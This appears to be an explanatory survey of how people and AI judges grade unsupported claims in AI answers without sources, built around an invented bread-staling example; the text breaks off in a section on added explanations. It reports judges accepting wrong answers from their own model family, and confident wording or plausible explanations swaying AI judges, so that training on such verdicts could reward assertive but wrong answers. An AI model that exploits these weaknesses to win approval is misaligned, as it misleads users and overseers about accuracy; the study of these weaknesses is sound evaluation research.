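# Judging unsupported claims in AI-generated answers when no sources are given

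## What an unsupported claim is and what a judge has to go on

AI models answer questions in confident prose, often without citing sources. A user, a paid rater, a specialist or an AI judge (a language model that grades answers) then has to decide how good the answer is. In no-source judging, the judge sees the question and the answer but has no citations, search engine or reference answer (a trusted answer for comparison). Researchers have mostly studied this problem in work on long-form question answering and hallucination, the field's term for fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

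Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale and receives two answers, both invented for this example. Answer A reads: "Bread goes stale because it dries out. From the moment a loaf leaves the oven, moisture escapes through the crust. A typical loaf loses 40% of its water in the first 24 hours, and this is why it feels hard the next day." Answer B reads: "Its the starch. In oven starch goes soft, then when bread is cold it go back into crystals and crystals is hard. Drying is not the main thing. Fridge make it quicker."

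Answer B is right. According to *Porous Crumb Structure of Leavened Baked Products*, most of the literature attributes staling mainly to changes in amylopectin, one of the two molecules in starch, which slowly returns to a crystalline form after baking. *Starch-Based Functional Ingredients in Baking* explains the firming of crumb in storage the same way. Food scientists can measure the crystals by warming a sample of crumb and recording the heat needed to melt them. In *Enhancement of Textural and Sensory Characteristics of Wheat Bread*, the melting signal, at around 48 to 53 °C, grew in every bread as it aged.

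Answer A is still partly right, although the 40% figure is invented. Loss of moisture also hardens the crumb, and *Impact of Storing Condition on Staling and Microbial Spoilage Behavior of Bread* describes how a loaf dries once a cut has broken the barrier of the crust. But a stale loaf can weigh almost as much as a fresh one, so drying alone cannot explain staling.

### Unsupported, false, unsettled and unfaithful

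A claim is one statement in an answer that somebody could check by itself. In practice, claims can be hard to separate. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) noted that linguistics offers no clear definition of a claim, and had their raters judge whole sentences instead. But one sentence can contain several claims. The last sentence of answer A contains two, a figure for water loss and a statement that this loss makes the bread hard.

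A claim is supported if the judge has evidence for it, and unsupported otherwise. Support therefore depends on who is judging. The starch explanation, for example, is true, but it is unsupported for a reader who has only the two answers and supported for one who also has the relevant food science.

Researchers differ on what counts as support. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, an early OpenAI system that searched the web and cited what it found, let raters treat a claim as supported if it had a reliable reference or was common knowledge. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic". This stricter rule is less pedantic than it looks, because the looser one can let false claims through. Many people take it for common knowledge that bread goes stale by drying out, so answer A could pass as supported while being wrong.

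A claim is false if good evidence contradicts it, as with the claim that drying out is the main cause of staling. A claim is unsettled if the judge can neither confirm nor refute it with the available evidence. The 40% figure is unsettled for a judge without sources, because it sounds high but could still be true. Every unsettled claim is unsupported, but a judge can refute some unsupported claims. Reading more does not always settle a claim. For example, an answer might add that water moves from the starch to the gluten (the protein network of the dough) as bread ages. *Porous Crumb Structure of Leavened Baked Products* supports this, but *Impact of Storing Condition on Staling and Microbial Spoilage Behavior of Bread* reports that water moves from the gluten to the starch.

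Faithfulness is agreement with a particular document. If the judge also had a baker's leaflet that gave drying out as the cause of staling, answer A's opening would be faithful to the leaflet despite being false, and answer B's true opening would be unfaithful.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. Let R be the reference answer and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts it. R ⊭ c means only that R does not give enough evidence for c, which is a much weaker finding than contradiction. Two tests follow:

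- Reference faithfulness: the answer fails if R ⊭ c for at least one of its claims.
- Factual correctness: the answer fails if, for at least one of its claims, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is untrue.

With the reference answer "Starch in the crumb recrystallises; drying out is not the main cause", the tests give these results:

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
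|---|---|---|
| The starch explanation alone | Pass | Pass |
| The starch explanation, plus "the fridge slows it down" | Fail | Fail |
| Answer A | Fail | Fail |
| Answer B, with its remark that the fridge speeds staling | Fail | Pass |

Answer B loses marks on the stricter test for its added claim that refrigeration speeds staling, even though the claim is true. That test suits a summary, which should stay within its document, but it works poorly for checking whether an answer is correct.

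Neither test works without a reference answer. If R is empty, every answer that makes a factual claim fails on faithfulness, and no answer can contradict R. The judge can only assess whether each specific claim is true. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators consult outside sources when the reference did not settle the point, but a judge without sources has to decide from memory.

Published definitions do not always keep these verdicts apart. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines fabrication as stating facts that nobody can verify against established knowledge, but its example is a "chromoflare device" that is annotated as nonexistent. A judge without sources can often honestly conclude only that it cannot verify a claim, which is a weaker finding than that something does not exist. The same taxonomy labels the statement that 19 EU states use the euro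 a contradiction and gives 20 as the correct number, though 19 was correct until Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023. For questions whose answers change over time, Nakano and colleagues told one group of raters to accept anything that had been accurate within the past ten years, which would include 19.

### One word, two measurements

Older studies of long-form answers used "factuality" to mean two different things. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compares the instructions given to earlier raters. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) asked raters which answer was factually correct. They gave the raters no documents but let them search Wikipedia. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues asked raters whether the documents cited with an answer supported it. If answer A cited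 a web page that repeats the drying theory, it would win on factuality under the WebGPT instructions, while answer B would win under those of Krishna, Roy and Iyyer.

Both meanings occur within the WebGPT project. When its researchers compared the system's answers with popular answers from the forum Reddit, they removed the citations, hired new raters and asked them which answer was "more factually accurate", advising them to look up anything that was not obvious. Xu and colleagues later gathered 469 factuality comparisons, 149 from WebGPT and 320 from Krishna's team. They warned that cited documents can be wrong or out of date, so an answer that agrees with them may still be incorrect.

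The meaning of "faithfulness" has also changed. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, answers must be faithful to the user's prompt, so an answer that misreads the question counts as unfaithful. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that overlapping classification schemes are still in use and that the field has not settled on one. A factuality or faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the judges compared the answer with.

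### Fluency, coherence and core content

Fluency is how well the sentences read, regardless of their content. Only answer A is fluent. Coherence is how well the parts of an answer fit together and follow from one another. Answer B is more coherent than its grammar suggests: starch softens, crystals return, and crystals are hard. Answer A is also coherent, since moisture escapes, the loaf dries and the bread hardens, but a false explanation can be coherent too.

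A judge can assess both qualities from the answer alone, so they are the easiest to grade when nothing else is available. The wording of the instructions still matters. Krishna and colleagues treated less repetition as a sign of coherence, and answer B repeats very little. Under the short WebGPT instructions, raters judged which answer was easier to follow, which favours answer A. Liu and colleagues had raters say how far they agreed that a response was "fluent and cohesive", so a rater who found answer B logical but badly written could not have recorded both opinions.

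They also found that well-written answers can lack support. They tested four commercial AI search engines on 1,450 queries. Responses averaged 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for perceived usefulness, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. YouChat had the highest ratings for both fluency and usefulness, yet citations fully supported just 11.1% of its sentences. The other 88.9% were not necessarily false, because the study measured whether a reader could check a statement against its citations, which they distinguish from whether the statement is factual.

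An answer's core content is the claims that answer the question. In answer A, the core claim is about drying out, and the 40% figure is a side detail. In answer B, the core claim is about starch, and the fridge is a side detail. The human graders for *HalluScore* made a similar distinction. When the main answer was correct, they separately recorded any incorrect or unsupported details that came with it.

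### Who judges, in what format, and with what in view

Crowd workers do small paid tasks online and usually have no training in the subject. Liu and colleagues used 34 crowd workers, who typically spent about four minutes on a response. Experts know the field and cost more. Xu and colleagues hired 13, each with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers. They also sampled 50 written justifications from these experts and 50 from WebGPT's raters. Factuality came up 36 times in the experts' sample and 20 times in the raters', but the comparison is loose because the two groups had judged different questions. An AI judge relies on what it learned in training, which may include cereal chemistry, the popular theory about drying, or both.

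The format of the task determines what a judge can express in a verdict. When the judge picks the better of two answers, the result does not show whether the winner was chosen for its content or its grammar. Scoring one answer at a time gives a grade that does not depend on another answer, but the judge can no longer see when two answers give conflicting main explanations, a hint that at least one is wrong. A checklist splits the verdict into criteria. Xu and colleagues prompted their experts to consider, among other things, whether each answer covered every part of the question, was easy to follow, and contained errors, with a quotation and a reference for each error if possible. Even with separate criteria, a judge's general impression of an answer can influence every score (the halo effect).

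The information judges receive varies as much as the format. In one mode of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge receives a question and an answer and must declare the answer true or false "using your own knowledge". A second mode adds web search results. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead supplies a reference answer and forbids outside knowledge. A model could grade the bread answers correctly under that prompt with no knowledge of bread. Human raters have worked under similarly mixed conditions, including in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking.

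| Study | Judge | Evidence beyond question and answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students | None supplied; Wikipedia allowed | Choice between two |
| Nakano and colleagues, full instructions | Contractors, usually with a degree | Passages that the answer cites | Checklist, then choice between two |
| Nakano and colleagues, short instructions | New contractors | None supplied; search engine advised | Choice between two on three criteria |
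| Xu and colleagues | Experts | None supplied; could cite their own | Choice between two, with reasons |
| Liu and colleagues | Crowd workers | Cited web pages, for the ratings of support | Scores for one answer |
| Jain and colleagues | Crowd workers and an AI rater | Their own web searches | Label for one sentence |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, first mode | AI judge | None | True or false for one answer |
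| *BERT-as-a-Judge* | AI judge | Reference answer | True or false for one answer |

Only the first mode of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is strictly no-source judging. The closest human studies allowed some searching, but volunteers in the study by Krishna and colleagues still said that correctness was hard to assess on unfamiliar technical topics and that experts would do it better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes judging without extra material as the simplest and most common arrangement for AI judges.

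These conditions are worth recording alongside any result. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied only what AI judges were shown, across seven benchmarks and three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, and found that what a judge saw mattered more than which judge it was. Extra material did not always help. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer, but on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article undid most of the benefit of having the article.

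Studies of judges also report how often they agree. Two judges who each approve nine answers in ten at random will agree on 82% of them, so raw agreement can make judges look more reliable than they are. Chance-corrected agreement counts only the agreement beyond what such guessing would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Two annotators for Valjakka and colleagues reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.808 on 300 answers, using reference answers and with permission to look things up.

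### Where the verdicts go

Many verdicts are used in benchmarks. Developers of hallucination detectors, for example, test them on answers already labelled as sound or hallucinated, and if a label is wrong, a detector that judged the answer correctly is marked wrong. Other verdicts are used to test products, as in the audit of the four search engines. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from real responses by Google's Gemini, and they treat such ratings as a signal for training, monitoring and evaluating models.

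A mistaken verdict has its widest effect when it is used to train a model. Nakano and colleagues used about 16,000 comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Raters had often marked individual claims for support and relevance, but the reward model learned only from the final overall verdict, with "much better" and "better" merged. Training it to predict some of the other ratings too brought no significant gain in accuracy. If raters in such a scheme preferred answer A for its polish, the reward model would learn to favour answers like it, and nothing in its training data would show that answer B had the chemistry right.

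## What a judge can know when no source is given

A judge who has only the two bread answers must grade them from memory, so the verdict depends on what the judge already believes about staling. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model based on this idea. In the model, an AI judge without a reference answer in effect solves the question itself and checks whether the answer under review matches its own solution, so how well it can grade depends on how well it can answer the question.

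### Grading by solving

The model covers questions with one right answer among k possible answers, so a four-option multiple-choice question has k = 4. It makes three assumptions:

- The judge reaches its own solution independently of the answer under review. That solution is right with probability c, the judge's competence.
- When the judge's solution is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
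- The judge approves an answer that matches its own solution and rejects any other.

The judge approves a right answer exactly when its own solution is right, which has probability c. It approves a wrong answer only when its own solution is the same wrong answer. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c, and its wrong answer then has one chance in k − 1 of matching, so it approves wrong answers at a rate of (1 − c)/(k − 1).

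Chen and colleagues combine the two rates in a measure called AUC (short for "area under the curve"). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUC is the chance that the judge scores the right one higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge who flips a coin has 0.5. If the judge can only approve or reject, AUC equals half of 1 plus the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. Putting in the two rates gives:

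AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

On questions with four options, a judge with c = 0.6 approves 60% of right answers and 0.4/3, or 13.3%, of wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer are paired at random, the judge approves only the right one in 52% of pairs, gives both the same verdict in about 43%, and approves only the wrong one in the remaining 5%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.73.

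The same judge does better when answers are in free text. Two independent mistakes almost never match, because so many wrong answers are possible. The judge therefore approves hardly any wrong answers, and its AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, or 0.80. A judge with c = 1/k is only guessing. With four options and c = 0.25, it approves 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5.

### Mistakes that judge and answerer share

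The second assumption is the most doubtful, because some wrong answers are much more popular than others. If the answerer and the judge have both learned the theory that drying causes staling, the judge will approve answer A.

Let r be the rate at which the judge's own solution matches a wrong answer. The formula becomes:

AUC = (1 + c − r)/2

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Taking 0.6 as a realistic value for c gives r = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and lowers the AUC from 0.73 to 0.68. This assumes that the judge is no worse on the questions the answerer got wrong, but it probably is, which would lower the AUC further.

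Shared errors affect a weak judge more. With c = 0.3 and evenly spread errors, its AUC would be 0.53. With the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured, r is 0.42 and the AUC falls to 0.44, which is worse than chance even though the judge's competence is above the guessing level of 0.25. Competence above 1/k is therefore necessary but not sufficient for useful grading. Random variation in a judge's scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5, so the first formula is best treated as an upper limit.

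Using a judge from another company does not remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures, so the judges on a panel may share errors too. They then graded models using one model's answers as the key. This judge overrated less accurate models because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong.

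The overlap is greatest when a model grades its own answers or those of another model in its family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 models check solutions on nine benchmarks without an answer key. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate checkers, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a model in the same family.

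### Where checking is easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Chen and colleagues say a judge can check for wrong units, and check boundary conditions and single steps of a proof, without solving the whole problem. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematical and logical tasks. A judge who knew nothing about bread could still reject an answer saying that a loaf loses half its water in the first hour and 40% of its water in the first day.

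Chen and colleagues therefore limit the model to questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. Even for these questions, the model may underestimate a judge that can follow a good argument but could not have produced it. The candidate's reasoning can lead such a judge to the solution, so it may grade more competently than its score when answering alone would suggest.

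The model fits long answers poorly. An explanation of staling contains several claims, and there is no natural value for k, the number of possible explanations. The model applies more easily to the core claim, since a judge can produce its own answer to what makes bread go stale and compare it with answer A. The model helps little with the 40% figure, because a judge is unlikely to have its own estimate of how much water a loaf loses in a day and would have no reason to trust one if it did.

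### Why a mix of easy and hard questions flatters a judge

A judge can achieve a high AUC without reading the answers. Suppose a test has an easy question and a hard one, with ten answers each. Nine of the answers to the easy question are right, but only one of the answers to the hard question is. If the judge approves every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one, it approves nine of the ten right answers and one of the ten wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.90.

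Yet this judge cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Comparing right and wrong answers only within each question shows this, because every pair is then a tie and the AUC falls to 0.5.

Honest judges benefit from the same effect, since questions that are easy for the answerer tend to be easy for the judge too. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps the versions that work better. Claude Haiku answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet scored the answers without seeing the correct ones. On factual questions, Sonnet's AUC was 0.855 when the researchers pooled all the answers and 0.735 when they compared answers within each question.

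They also had each judge answer the questions alone, which gave an estimate of c and so a ceiling for the AUC:

| Task | Judge | Competence | Ceiling | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Claude Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
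| Graduate science, four options | Claude Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| Graduate science, four options | Claude Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

Four of the five results stay under the ceiling. Haiku's science result exceeds it, but each science question had only one answer, so the only figure available was the pooled one, which makes results look better. The samples were small, at 198 to 360 answers per task, and staying under a ceiling is an easy test to pass. On factual questions, Haiku fell so far below its ceiling that something other than its competence must have limited its result.

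The mathematics result is better evidence for the model. Sonnet's competence in mathematics was close to the guessing level of 0.2, and its grading was no better than chance. Four judges from other model families also graded mathematics poorly, with pooled AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57, but reached 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions. On the science questions, three of them graded at about chance even though their competence, at 26% to 42%, was above the guessing level.

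A published benchmark score can be a poor estimate of competence, c. Sonnet scored 84% on the science questions it finished, but 63% when Chen and colleagues counted unfinished ones as unsolved. It scored 55% on similar questions that were less likely to have been in its training data. The ceiling would be 0.89 if c were 0.84, but only 0.70 if c were 0.55.

### What happens without the reference answer

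If judges grade by solving the question themselves, removing the reference answer should hurt their grading most on questions they cannot answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, so the results cover only the clearer cases.

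Five of the six models then served as judges. Because the experts had already graded the judges' own answers, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows each judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts when it graded one response at a time:

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human reference, judge had answered correctly | Human reference, judge had answered wrongly |
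|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had got wrong, although for Yi the difference was small. A human reference helped every judge, especially on those questions. Newer models than these would answer more of the questions correctly, but the comparison depends on whether the judge knew the answer to each question, not on how many answers it knew.

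In another condition, the judge used its own earlier answer as the reference, which is close to the situation that Chen and colleagues model. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from two, this raised its agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error overlap. The 0.30 is a small problem for the model, since a judge with the wrong solution should have almost no basis for choosing. GPT-4o may have spotted some errors without solving the question, or it may have found the right solution while grading after missing it the first time.

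A reference answer is only useful if it is right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the judges was 0.69 when they had human references, 0.46 when they had none, and 0.21 when they had references that people had edited to be wrong, though the judges occasionally overruled these. Benchmarks can also contain wrong references. The one that supplied the 40 extra questions came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those answers had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

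In other tests, removing the reference lowered judges' accuracy by different amounts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) says the developers of VerifyBench, a test of judges on reasoning questions, reported a drop of 5 to 18 percentage points. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage was mechanical, because a right answer in that test repeated the reference.

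The loss can be much larger when the question asks for something no model could have memorized. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. Many asked for statistics across the research literature, such as the median result for a group of devices or a trend over several years. The researchers computed the right answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems used Qwen3-14B to write a total of 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

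Claude Opus 5.5's chance-corrected agreement with the computed truth was 0.98 when it had the reference answers and 0.56 when it had only the question and the answer. Agreement for two small open models fell further, from 0.67 to 0.09 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.62 to 0.11 for Qwen3-8B. Without the reference answers, even Opus did about as well as chance on comparisons between materials and on trends over time.

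Giving Opus the passages each system had retrieved, and any database queries, raised its agreement only to 0.58. A set of at most eight passages cannot establish a median over hundreds of papers, so a judge can have plenty of relevant text and still lack evidence for the claim.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

These studies seem to disagree about whether judges are too lenient or too harsh. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human grades on a subset showed that the changes were generally improvements. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise reports that ratings without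 a reference cluster near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong when the judge sees them alone. Opus, by contrast, rejected almost a third of the right answers about solar cells.

Comparing these results requires two separate rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. These names are safer than "false positive", which means an accepted wrong answer in the work of Krumdick and colleagues but a wrongly flagged right answer in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Han and colleagues report both rates:

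| Judge | Reference answer | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy the judge reported (true value 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

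Without a reference, Opus was stricter than the small models, but it still approved about 69% of the right answers. It rejected about 284 of roughly 924 right answers and accepted about 400 of roughly 3,606 wrong ones. Its false rejection rate was almost three times its false acceptance rate, but wrong answers were so common that false acceptances still outnumbered false rejections. Opus therefore overstated the systems' accuracy.

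The model of Chen and colleagues helps explain why a capable judge might be strict. When a judge reaches the wrong solution to a free-text question, almost no answer, right or wrong, will match it, so most of the judge's errors will be false rejections. The results for Opus roughly fit this pattern. The small judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, far more than independent mistakes could produce by coincidence. They were probably approving whatever looked plausible, which violates the model's third assumption.

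The two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, were also grading answers written by Qwen3-14B, so one was grading its own answers and the other those of a closely related model. The effect was worst for the system that answered from memory alone. It was right only 4.2% of the time, yet both judges ranked it first of the six systems. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of the system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%.

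The same judge can be strict with one kind of answer and lenient with another. One of the six systems could query a database of device records, and Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that relied on retrieved text. Opus estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. These figures imply that Opus wrongly rejected about 16% of that system's correct answers, half its overall rate.

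A single summary figure can hide all of this. When Opus had the retrieved passages, its estimate of overall accuracy was 20.8%, almost exactly the true 20.4%. The estimate was this close because Opus rejected about 307 right answers and accepted about 321 wrong ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

Raw agreement is not much better. With neither passages nor references, Opus agreed with the truth on 84.9% of answers, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 79.6%. Given how often answers were right and how often Opus approved an answer, chance alone would produce about 66% agreement. Opus achieved 19 of the 34 percentage points available above chance, which gives its 0.56. Even accuracy measured on equal numbers of right and wrong answers does not show whether a judge's errors are false acceptances or false rejections. At 80% accuracy, the two error rates add up to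 40 percentage points, which could be split between them in any way.

The direction matters because it determines how a judge will treat better or worse systems. If p is the true share of right answers, the accuracy that a judge reports is:

reported accuracy = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

With the overall rates for Opus and p = 0.204, this gives the 23.0% in the table. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the same rates would give an estimate of only 58%. The estimate would be too high for any system with a true accuracy below about 27% and too low for any system above that, so the gap between a weak system and a strong one would look smaller than it is.

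Anyone who knows both rates can also invert the formula to estimate the true accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in a statistical estimate of this kind and extends the method to judges whose reliability varies across the data. Ignoring that variation can make the estimate worse. Correcting the reported 66.4% for the database system with the overall rates for Opus gives 95%, much further from the true 52.6% than the uncorrected figure. The rates have to be measured on the same kind of answers the judge will grade, which requires some answers whose correctness is already known. Kranti and Vajjala therefore recommend testing a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them.

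## How confident wording and added explanations sway judges

A judge who cannot remember why bread goes stale may grade answer A on how it is written. Answer A states its claims confidently and adds a mechanism, moisture escaping through the crust. The core claim would be just as false if the writer had hedged it ("I think it may be drying out") or left out the mechanism. In the model of Chen and colleagues, neither change would affect the grade, because the judge only compares the answer with a solution of its own. But in experiments that change one of these cues at a time, real judges respond to both.

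### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test on people in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first examining what goes into an overall quality score. Crowd workers read 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models, and marked each for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Other workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Chance-corrected agreement on the errors ranged from 0.64 for factual mistakes to 0.94 for refusals, which a rater can spot without knowing the subject.

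The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less. The effect of factual errors may be small because the workers who gave the scores didn't mind them much, or because they didn't notice them.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models instructions that the raters never saw. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another was to give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" reply, and two more were to use simple or complex language. One group of workers scored the quality of the resulting 1,500 texts, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was.

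Instructing a model to sound cautious might change how many errors it makes, as well as its tone. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rates. They also set refusals aside, because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

Compared with this check, crowd workers missed factual errors overall, more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. By this check, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written with no special instruction, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowd workers reported more errors in the cautious answers.

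The authors knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their check was not strictly unbiased. The hidden instructions also changed whole answers, so the assertive and cautious versions differed in more than tone.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of cause is hard to determine, since assertive answers may be better, or good answers may seem assertive to people. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which phrases such as "I am sure" raised users' trust in an answer. Longer answers also raised trust, even when they were less accurate.

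### One answer at a time, or two side by side

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, changed only the wording around each stated fact. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, starts with 320 short factual questions. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer has an assertive version and a hedged version that includes a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". Versions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) bring the total to 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, and it had the reference answer.

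When it scored answers singly, the judge accepted 99.84% of the right answers in assertive wording and 99.92% of those in hedged wording. The results were very different when it saw two answers together and had to name the more correct one or declare a tie:

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
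| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The same judge can produce both results if its preference for confident wording is too weak to change any single grade but still decides between otherwise equal answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge gives a right answer 1 point and a wrong one 0, adds 0.05 for confident wording, and approves anything above 0.5. A right answer then scores 1.05 if confident and 1.00 if hedged, so both pass when graded separately, but the confident one always wins when the two are compared. A confident wrong answer scores 0.05, so it still loses to a hedged right one.

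The example does not fit the pairs in which both answers were wrong. The assertive answer should have won those too, but the judge mostly called them ties. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the task favours short answers in the same form as the reference. That could explain the difference, because only a right answer can match the reference closely.

The reference answer also makes this an easy test for the judge, so the 2 reversals in 1,280 pairs are probably close to a best case. If a judge without sources cannot tell whether drying or starch is to blame, it might value the two bread answers at 0.50 and 0.52, and a bonus of 0.05 would then make the wrong one win.

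The finding for single answers is less secure than it appears from the numbers. In a pilot with 80 items from five questions, the same judge accepted 95% of right answers when they were worded assertively but only 60% when they were hedged. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of this gap to unnatural Hindi phrasing, and the gap disappeared in the repaired and much larger benchmark. They report that judges in the earlier EMBER benchmark penalized expressions of uncertainty in both formats.

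Training a model on this judge's choices would reward it for dropping its hedges, because the judge nearly always prefers the confident answer when both are right and barely penalizes confidence when an answer is wrong. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences may have a similar effect. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

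### Added explanations

An explanation changes an answer more than a confident tone does because it adds new claims. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges on questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw the picture but no reference answer. The main set had 180 questions with one answer each, 96 wrong and 84 right. The researchers kept the picture, question and answer the same and added or removed an explanation of 80 to 100 words supporting the answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and the explanations.

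Adding a plain explanation lowered the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers. The judges became more willing to accept answers in general, which is different from becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

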